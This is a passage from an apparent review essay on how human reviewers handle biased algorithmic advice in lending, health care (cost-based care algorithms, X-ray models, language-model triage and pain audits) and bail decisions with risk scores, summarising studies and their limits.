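Goyal and colleagues also measured perceived fairness and decisions, but found a different pattern. Explanations made their participants agree more with the AI's biased predictions, whether the bias came through gender or the university. Participants who saw gender in the explanations were better at recognising that the AI was unfair, but their decisions still became less fair.

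The task may partly explain this. Participants had to predict who would repay, and the researchers did not mention fairness in the first round. A participant could have thought it wrong to count gender against an applicant and still believed that gender helped predict repayment. Explaining a recommendation also gives people a reason to agree with it.

In the second round, after the researchers revealed the bias and its link to women's colleges, participants shown the university profiles predicted on-time repayment for more women. This made the predictions more equal, but that doesn't show that participants chose the women who would repay. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after they lost access to the AI.

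Together, the two studies suggest that an explanation can make reviewers override the AI more or less often. They differed in task, display and type of bias, so it isn't possible to say which difference mattered.

### How far questionnaires predict conduct

An organisation could survey its reviewers to find out whether they are likely to resist a biased model. Schoeffer and colleagues' results suggest that the answers would give some indication of how many recommendations the reviewers override, but not of whether they override the right ones. Other experiments give less reason to trust the answers even as a guide to the number of overrides. In the JRC study, people's reports of relying on the AI did not match their behaviour, and some of Wilson's participants called the advice poor but followed it.

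Perceived fairness is also a weak guide to how biased a model is. The fairness ratings that Green and Chen collected did not track the gap in the model's errors. Schoeffer's participants rated two equally biased models very differently because they saw which words each model used but not how often it was wrong about women.

Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude to a system as a whole, from reliance, which is what someone does with a particular recommendation. A reviewer who distrusts a model may still follow it because time is short or overriding seems risky, while someone who trusts it may override it out of confidence in their own judgement.

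If researchers ask about fairness before or during a task, people may adjust their decisions to match their answers. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore asked afterwards, but then people may adjust their answers to match their decisions. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking only some participants about fairness and checking whether their decisions differ from those of the other participants.

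People's views of what is fair can also change with a single piece of information. Schoeffer and colleagues cite studies in which participants were more willing to accept sensitive inputs after learning that the inputs made a model more accurate or its error rates more equal. A reviewer who objects to a model might therefore approve of the same model after reading its test results.

### Does a human reviewer make a decision seem fairer?

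People affected by these decisions rarely see the reviewer's work. They may learn only that a person was involved, and an organisation might hope that this makes its process seem fairer.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 participants read about Kim, who applies to a bank for a loan and is rejected a few hours later. The researchers varied whether a human expert oversaw the algorithm, whether the bank explained its decision, whether Kim could contest it, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. Participants then rated how fair the procedure was.

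The human expert made no detectable difference to the ratings. The data were about seven times as likely if the expert had no effect as if the expert had one. With 267 people, the study could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely. The right to contest the decision, however, clearly raised the ratings. Explanations improved people's ratings of the information Kim received.

A further, unplanned analysis suggested that having an expert in the process slightly lowered people's confidence that it was consistent and free of bias. In written comments, 39 participants said an algorithm helps to remove human prejudice. Yet 75 wanted more human involvement, including some who had read about a process that already had an expert. They wanted, for example, someone to handle borderline cases or a bank employee Kim could talk to. People who ask for a human may not mean an unseen expert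 who checks the algorithm's output.

Earlier studies conflict on whether people see decisions as fairer when a person and an algorithm make them together. Yurrita and colleagues cite a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees considered some decisions about them fairer when made this way. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found no evidence that people see such decisions as fairer than fully automated ones. The type of decision may matter. According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, Nagtegaal found that people prefer human decisions for complex tasks and algorithmic ones for simple tasks. People may consider a loan decision based on income and credit score simple enough for an algorithm.

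Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, also doubt that human oversight alone makes a process seem fairer, but they rely on Yurrita's experiment and add no separate evidence. When they wrote the paper, they were still collecting answers to their own questionnaire for people in Bangladesh.

When a reviewer makes a process seem fairer, the organisation benefits even if the reviewer corrects nothing. Applicants who learn that an expert checked the algorithm may not complain, even if the expert approved all its decisions. Their complaints might have exposed the bias to the organisation and given the applicants a chance of a different decision.

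The same could happen with appeals. Yurrita's participants rated the procedure as fairer when they learned that Kim could contest the rejection, even though they weren't told how often appeals succeed. A bank that rejected every appeal could describe its process in the same words. Even with an appeal, though, participants rated Kim's chance to have a say below the midpoint of a scale from −3 to 3. They rated it at −0.81 or −0.65, depending on the type of appeal, compared with −1.84 without one.

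## Biased advice in health care

Unlike rejected loan applicants, who at least know that the bank made a decision, patients whom a hospital's model leaves out of a care programme may never learn that the programme exists, so they can't complain. In the best-known case, outside researchers found the bias by going through a hospital's records.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of these algorithms using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

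The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But someone who lives far from a clinic or can't take time off work costs less than an equally ill person who sees a specialist every month. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same level of illness. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races, so anyone who checked its predictions only against later costs would have found nothing wrong.

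The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This would have raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

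Doctors could have corrected some of this. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received further information and considered whether the programme would help. The table compares the patients who enrolled with two simulated alternatives.

| How patients are chosen | Black share of enrolled patients |
|---|---|
| At random among people with similar scores | 18.3% |
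| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Those with the most predicted chronic conditions among people with similar scores | 26.9% |

The doctors therefore achieved about a tenth of the improvement possible without changing any scores. The comparison is rough because administrative rules also affected who enrolled. Still, the doctors knew their patients and could read their medical histories. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect a lack of past treatment rather than good health.

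### Changes since the audit

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Under this version, Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller. Their audit covered one algorithm at one hospital, so it can't show how many similar tools have the same fault or how many developers have fixed it.

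Auditors can use *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* to check whether the outcome a model predicts is a suitable proxy for patients' health or needs. Its developers piloted the checklist on models of hospital readmission. In December 2023, US regulators announced rules requiring developers to disclose more about how they train clinical decision tools, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Disclosure helps only if somebody draws the right conclusion from it. For example, a hospital that reads that a tool predicts cost still has to realise that cost understates some patients' needs.

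Medical societies have been removing race from clinical formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that doctors should stop considering race when interpreting lung-function tests. The older formulas used lower normal values for Black patients, so a reading that would have worried a doctor in a White patient could pass as normal in a Black patient. Removing race addresses that problem, but it would not have changed the cost algorithm, which never used race.

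### Bias in medical images

A model that reads X-rays can infer a patient's race or sex even if nobody enters it. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes models trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. On new images, most of the models were accurate overall, but their accuracy differed between men and women and between Black and White patients. The models that best predicted patients' race, sex and age tended to have the largest accuracy gaps. They may have been using these characteristics as shortcuts to a diagnosis.

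The researchers reduced the gaps, but Inside Precision Medicine reports that the fixes worked only for patients similar to those in the training data. A hospital that buys a model therefore can't rely on a fairness test that the developer ran on another hospital's patients. Judy Gichoya, who co-wrote the study, told the HMP Global Learning Network that official authorisation requires good performance but does not always involve an explicit evaluation of fairness.

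Some bias may enter before training begins, because developers often use software to turn radiologists' written reports into labels for X-rays. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a test of four such tools, including ChatGPT-4, against the judgement of three radiologists. The best tools were more than 92% accurate, but all four made the most errors for patients over 80, with an average error rate of 15.8%. A model trained on these labels would learn from less accurate data about the oldest patients.

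### Bias in language models

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can give advice on almost any case a doctor describes. Researchers usually test them for bias by submitting the same case many times and changing only the patient's identity.

For *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million responses. According to UCSF's summary, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when the case did not call for them. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI far more often for high-income patients than for low-income ones. A group can therefore get too much of one kind of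 care and too little of another, which a single measure of total treatment would miss.

Pain treatment is an obvious place to look for bias because human doctors have a poor record there. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews evidence that US doctors give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities. In one experiment, half of the White medical students and trainee doctors held false beliefs about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower.

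Young and Matthews looked for the same pattern in 17 language models. Their cases included six of their own and 50 written by clinicians, each with eight versions of the patient (four races and two sexes). Some versions stated race and sex, while others gave only a name, in case an explicit label made the models more careful. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Differences in pain ratings were all less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

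Their evidence on opioids is weaker. The smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups, so it could have missed a bias as large as the one they cite among human clinicians in an emergency department, where 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. The choice of model also made a large difference. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another, though differences in software and prompts may explain some of that gap.

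These results don't necessarily contradict Omar's. The two teams used different models and asked for different decisions, and many of the largest effects in Omar's study involved income, housing and sexuality, which Young and Matthews did not vary. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage that compared recommendations with what later happened to patients. It found harmful changes in priority when a patient was homeless or had a psychiatric history, but not when only race changed.

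Random variation also makes some audits look more alarming than they should. Young and Matthews cite tests in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when researchers repeated an identical request. In another audit, five models changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions when only the patient's gender changed. The lower figure could be mostly noise, but the higher one is hard to explain that way. Even real changes may not be bias against one group, because some women might move up the queue while others move down. An audit therefore has to report the direction of the changes as well as their number.

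Other recent audits have found differences that vary by model and task. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that suggested diagnoses often changed when only the patient's sex did, and that each model was consistently biased in its own direction. When the models were allowed to decline to guess a patient's sex, they guessed less often, but their diagnoses still differed by sex. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication.

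Most of these audits compare final answers, but a doctor also reads the model's reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model can give two patients the same diagnosis while assuming that one is less likely to take their medicine. A doctor who accepts that assumption might choose a different treatment, or record the assumption in the patient's notes for the next doctor to read.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

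Clinicians partly determine whether biased advice harms patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave biased advice to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read real cases of sudden respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

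Each participant did two cases alone, then six with an AI model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model with a built-in bias. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older. Another, according to Axios, rated heart failure as highly likely if the patient was overweight. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

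| Advice | Accuracy | Change from working alone (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heatmaps improved accuracy with the biased model by about two points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly have been between a loss of 2.7 points and a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps did highlight irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 or body fat in overweight patients. But to use that clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was using it as a sign of age, and know that age alone doesn't establish pneumonia. Explanations may add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically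 impactful?* reviews a study in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Biased advice lowered accuracy about four times as much as standard advice raised it, but a hospital might not notice the loss. Suppose 10% of patients are over 80, and the model misleads clinicians about all of them but helps with everyone else. If the averages in the table held, overall accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points while accuracy for patients over 80 would fall by 11.3 points.

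The experiment shows that clinicians followed bad advice, but it is a weaker test of whether they can recognise bias against a subgroup, because each saw only three biased predictions and had little chance to notice a pattern. The biases that Malcom and Smith and Axios describe also led to overdiagnosis in a subgroup. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives an example of the opposite problem. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that women are at lower risk. Clinicians would then see a reassuring prediction rather than a surprising diagnosis.

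### A recommendation or a flag

The wording of biased advice can change its effect. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line about men having mental health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

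The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or White, and whether the summary described him as Muslim or did not mention religion. They also trained a language model to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men, which took only 2,000 short example sentences. Some participants saw the model's output as a recommendation ("you should call for police help"). Others saw either a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence or no flag.

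The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of calling the police for two groups of callers. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called them for about 40% of Black men in the same situation.

| Odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black compared with White | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
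| Clinicians: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Public: Black compared with White | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Public: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios in the "biased recommendation" column differ significantly from 1. Participants showed no detectable bias without the model's advice, and clinicians were swayed by its bias much as the public were. Adam and colleagues caution that stating a man's race outright may not trigger prejudices that a name, voice or photograph would.

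The strongest evidence that a flag is safer is how closely people followed the advice. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so (odds ratio 2.82), while a biased flag had no detectable effect (0.87). But flags don't help if people also ignore them when the model is right, and the public largely ignored flags from an unbiased model too. Clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased model (1.57), which is more encouraging. They may have found the biased model unreasonable because it suggested calling the police more often overall. If so, they might not have caught a biased model that suggested it less often.

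### A fair model and a wider gap

AI can increase inequality even when its advice isn't biased. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that was about equally accurate for every skin tone. Doctors from 39 countries looked at photographs of skin diseases and listed up to three possible diagnoses. They then saw the model's suggestion and could add it to the list, make it their leading diagnosis or ignore it. The main analysis covered 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors.

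Without AI, the dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of images and the primary-care doctors for 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate for dark skin, although for dermatologists the gap was clear only in their leading diagnoses. The same disease can look different on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin.

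The next table covers the eight most common diseases in the experiment.

| | Dermatologists | Primary-care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, without AI | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, with AI | 36% | 22% |
| Any listed diagnosis correct, without AI | 37% | 17% |
| Any listed diagnosis correct, with AI | 60% | 47% |
| Change in the gap between light and dark skin | None detected | 5 points wider |

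The AI model was right only 47% of the time, but it helped both kinds of doctor. Primary-care doctors improved on dark skin too, though less than on light skin. Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompted doctors to consider diseases they had not thought of, and that primary-care doctors knew less about which of these they could rule out on dark skin. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that primary-care doctors who saw mostly White patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

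A hospital could reasonably use this AI despite the wider gap, because patients of every skin tone would get worse diagnoses without it. But testing the model alone would not have shown that the gap would grow, or that it would grow only when generalists used it.

These doctors were also much better at resisting bad advice than those in Jabbour's study. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of their leading diagnoses fell by only 1.2 points, and they replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. They had committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's and learned the right answer after every image, and either may have helped. They also had fewer correct diagnoses to begin with, so there were fewer that bad advice could change.

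### Doctors reviewing language-model advice

Experiments have so far provided little evidence on whether doctors catch bias in language models' advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US doctors watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The script was the same for everyone, but half of the doctors saw a White man and half saw a Black woman. The doctors answered four questions about the patient's care, then could change their answers after getting advice from GPT-4.

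Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the advice barely changed the difference between the groups. With 25 doctors in each group and only one case, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. More importantly, GPT-4's prepared advice was the same for both patients. The result suggests that doctors accepted fair advice equally for each patient, but the trial didn't test whether they would notice worse advice for the Black woman.

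In other trials, researchers plant errors in the advice without linking them to a patient group. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Researchers could test for bias with the same design by putting the errors mainly in advice about one group. They would then need to measure how often doctors corrected the advice for each group, as well as how many errors they caught in total.

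In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, 62% worried that AI would replicate human biases. That worry might make them check AI recommendations more carefully, but it doesn't help them identify which ones to check.

### Advice used for some patients only

*Bias in medical AI* warns that doctors may also make patient groups benefit unequally from AI if they follow its advice for some groups and override it for others. Prejudice could cause this, but so could a rule intended to prevent discrimination.

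*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a doctor is liable for following a biased algorithm if this leads to the wrong treatment for a patient from a disadvantaged group. Such a rule could backfire. In an invented example, a doctor working alone chooses the right treatment for 70% of patients. The AI is right for 90% of White patients and 80% of Black patients, so using it would help both groups.

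Any wrong treatment carries a penalty of one unit for the doctor, in distress and lost reputation. Following the AI to a wrong treatment for a Black patient adds one more unit, in liability. For a Black patient, the expected penalty is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 with the AI and 0.3 without it, so a doctor who wants to minimize the penalty will ignore the AI. For a White patient, the expected penalty is 0.1 with the AI and 0.3 without it, so the doctor will use it. As a result, White patients get the right treatment 90% of the time and Black patients 70%, a gap twice as large as it would be if the doctor followed the biased AI for everyone.

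### Missed diagnoses

Doctors often discover false alarms quickly. If an AI model wrongly flags a patient for cancer, a scan or biopsy will usually show the mistake. But if the model misses a patient's cancer, the patient may go home reassured. When the disease appears a year later, perhaps at a different hospital, doctors may not connect it with the earlier prediction.

This makes under-diagnosis of a subgroup hard to find even in the hospital's own statistics. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups have a disease, and the hospital tests only the people its model flags.

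| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and tested | 100 | 50 |
| Disease confirmed | 80 | 40 |
| Share of flags that were right | 80% | 80% |
| People missed | 20 | 60 |

The hospital can see the middle three rows, and they look fine. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, so the doctors who order the tests have no reason to distrust the model. The false negative rate is 20% in group A and 60% in group B, but the hospital can discover this only if it tests some of the people the model did not flag or follows up with them later. If it trains the next model on its confirmed cases, that model will learn that the disease is half as common in group B as in group A.

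Safeguards against bad AI advice could worsen bias against some patients. For example, a model can withhold its low-confidence predictions so that clinicians rely on their own judgement in those cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more missed diagnoses. If a model's confidence is low more often for patients who were rare in its training data, many of the additional missed diagnoses could be theirs.

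## Judges and risk scores

Most of the doctors and recruiters in the experiments so far knew they were taking part in research. Judges, however, use risk scores in real hearings, and courts record what defendants do next, so researchers can study how judges respond to advice in their ordinary work. They have found that judges often reject the advice, but it is much harder to establish whether doing so makes decisions better or fairer.

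### How a score reaches a judge

More than 40 US jurisdictions have adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. Courts use it soon after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. It is a simple points system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that its developers appear to have estimated the weights with a standard statistical method and rounded them to whole numbers.

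The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant, including age, charges and previous convictions, but not race or sex. It produces a six-level score for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new arrest for violence. A second formula, the Decision-Making Framework, combines these results with local considerations, such as the county's resources and tolerance for misbehaviour, to produce a recommendation. Two counties could therefore give a defendant identical scores but recommend different treatment.

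In Dane County, Wisconsin, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommends either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to get out, or a "signature bond", which requires only a promise to return to court. Court commissioners act as judges at bail hearings, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* confirms that they do not have to follow the PSA. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them for allegedly punching his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence a signature bond. The official in charge said it was "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

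Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered what judges need to know about such scores in *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which it accepted sex-specific scoring. Eric Loomis had objected to a judge's use of COMPAS at his sentencing. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any pre-sentence report containing a score to warn the judge that:

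- the company keeps its method secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs each factor;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
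- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads this warning learns that the scores may be biased, but not by how much or in which cases. The warning may make judges warier of every score without helping them find the wrong ones.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

For two and a half years, Dane County gave judges the PSA in a random half of eligible hearings and withheld it in the rest. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They could calculate the PSA's recommendation for every defendant, including those whose judge never saw it.

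| PSA recommendation | Judge required cash bail without seeing the PSA | Judge required cash bail after seeing the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it 75.5% of the time, which could easily look like deference. But judges who did not see it made the same choice 69.9% of the time. The advice therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. This is the comparison that was missing for the police in Durham. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give about 70% as the rate for judges who saw the PSA, but in the trial's own table it is the rate for those who did not.)

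The researchers used random assignment to get around the selective labels problem and find out whether the advice reduced errors. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each, X, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Judges without the PSA give signature bonds to 560 of those X people, and judges with it give them to 540. Judges without the PSA therefore require cash unnecessarily from X − 560 people and judges with it from X − 540, which is 20 more whatever the value of X.

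The researchers found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors. This was true for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, and separately for White, non-White, female and male defendants. The evidence on subgroups is weaker because only about 400 defendants were women, about 150 of them non-White. The researchers also grouped all non-White defendants together.

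Imai and colleagues (2023) also found no clear effect in an earlier analysis of nearly the same data. The journal version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), reached the same conclusions. The trial's final report, *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report* by Danser, Greiner and colleagues, covered more cases. It found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations, with no change in missed hearings, new arrests, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, had already announced that all eligible defendants in custody would have a printed PSA from January 2020, four years before the county's justice council heard the final results.

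The trial may have underestimated the PSA's influence. The same judges decided cases with and without it, so they could have learned what it tends to recommend and applied that when they had no printout. The researchers assumed this did not happen and used only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible.

### What if the judge had obeyed?

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if every decision had followed the PSA's recommendation. When the PSA recommended cash but the judge chose a signature bond, the defendant's later behaviour shows whether the judge or the PSA was right. The uncertainty comes from cases where the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash. There were only 159 of these, so the researchers could calculate usefully narrow upper and lower limits for the PSA's performance.

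The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, and the difference was especially large for non-White defendants. For them, it would also have made significantly more errors overall in predicting new arrests and new violent arrests. Because the judges could depart from the PSA, many people, disproportionately non-White, did not have to pay for their release. The judges were more lenient than the PSA in general, and its harsher recommendations affected non-White defendants more, so the trial doesn't show that the judges were trying to correct a racial bias.

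Whether the judges' decisions were better depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judges only if requiring cash unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, the data favour the judges even if requiring cash unnecessarily is only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for a violent crime. Only 5% of the defendants had a new violent arrest, but the PSA recommended cash for more than a third, so most of those recommendations had to be false positives by that measure.

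### Comparing judges at equal release rates

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a larger study, reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges. It examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city used its own points-based tool instead of the PSA. The tool recommended detention only for defendants with the highest score for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of the total. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

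The judges usually decided before the hearing, using a printed report. The report contained the scores, everything the algorithm had used, and details the algorithm had not used, such as the defendant's race, sex, address and exact charges. To test whether judges used this additional information well, the researchers compared them with the algorithm in four steps.

1. **Find judges with similar defendants.** The court runs day and night, and judges take turns. People arrested at the same time and place therefore get a judge more or less by chance, so differences in outcomes reflect the judges and not the cases.
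2. **Hold the release rate fixed.** A strict judge could have less misconduct among released defendants simply by releasing fewer people. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers compared those 80 with the 80 whom the algorithm rated as the lowest risk. Any difference then comes from whom the judge chose, not how many.
3. **Estimate the outcomes nobody saw.** The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. To estimate their misconduct, the researchers took everyone below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate for them against the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Because the judges had similar defendants, the end of the line estimates what would have happened if a judge had released them all.
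4. **Repeat the estimate for different scores and allow for chance.** This gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every judge's release rate. The researchers then adjusted for random variation, which can make a judge with few cases look unusually good or bad.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, estimates that judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. The 2.4-point estimate comes from the working paper, and the 90% and 10% figures also appear in the published version's abstract.

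According to the working paper, releasing everyone would also have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%, but total misconduct would have risen somewhat because the judges released only 83% of defendants. Out of every 100 people arrested, about 13 were released and then committed misconduct. Releasing all 100 would have raised that number to about 15, but no one would have been jailed before trial.

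The method relies heavily on the third step, because the line extends beyond what some judges did. But many judges released nearly everyone at the lower scores, so the line did not have to extend far there. Under a more cautious version of the calculation, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Biased arrest records could make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. But the researchers got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which don't depend on where police patrol, so biased arrest data can't explain the whole result.

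### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues looked for traits that distinguished the judges who did well. Those judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Their experience, race, sex, political affiliation and legal training made no significant difference. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

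The better judges used the facts the algorithm considered in much the same way as the other judges, but differed in how they used other information.

| | Better judges, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Defendants with no phone or an out-of-state address | More willing to release them |
| Defendants charged with violence against an adult | Less willing to release them |
| Cash bail | Used it about 10 points less often |
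| Supervision before trial | Required it about 13 points more often |
| Drug and alcohol conditions | Required them about 9 points more often |

An out-of-state address did little to predict misconduct, even though it looks like a reason to expect that someone will flee. Judges who relied on it added an error that the algorithm had not made.

Unrelated cases also influenced judges' decisions. Judges occasionally heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Over their next four shifts, they were 5.4 percentage points less likely to release other defendants. The drop came from the weaker judges, with no measurable change among the better ones. It was also concentrated among non-White defendants, whose chance of release fell by 10 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for White defendants. The stricter decisions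 did not noticeably reduce misconduct among the people released.

Testing the algorithm alone would not reveal this reaction. An audit of a judge's decisions over a year might miss it too, because release rates returned to normal within a few shifts.

Twenty-eight judges also answered a survey about what mattered to them when setting cash bail. The weaker judges gave more weight than the better ones to demographic facts, especially race, and less to mental health, drug use and how much money the defendant had. With so few judges, these answers are only suggestive, but they fit the court records.

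On average, the better judges were also fairer by the researchers' measure, which compared release rates for White and non-White defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. They reduced the algorithm's racial disparity but did not eliminate it. About a third of all judges had a smaller disparity than the algorithm, so some judges were fairer than the algorithm but less accurate.

The division into better and weaker judges is rougher than these comparisons suggest. The researchers put a judge in the weaker group only if the judge had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so someone with an 85% probability would count as one of the better judges. The better judges as a group beat the algorithm by about 1.5 percentage points, but some of them may not have.

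### Leniency that reaches some defendants more than others

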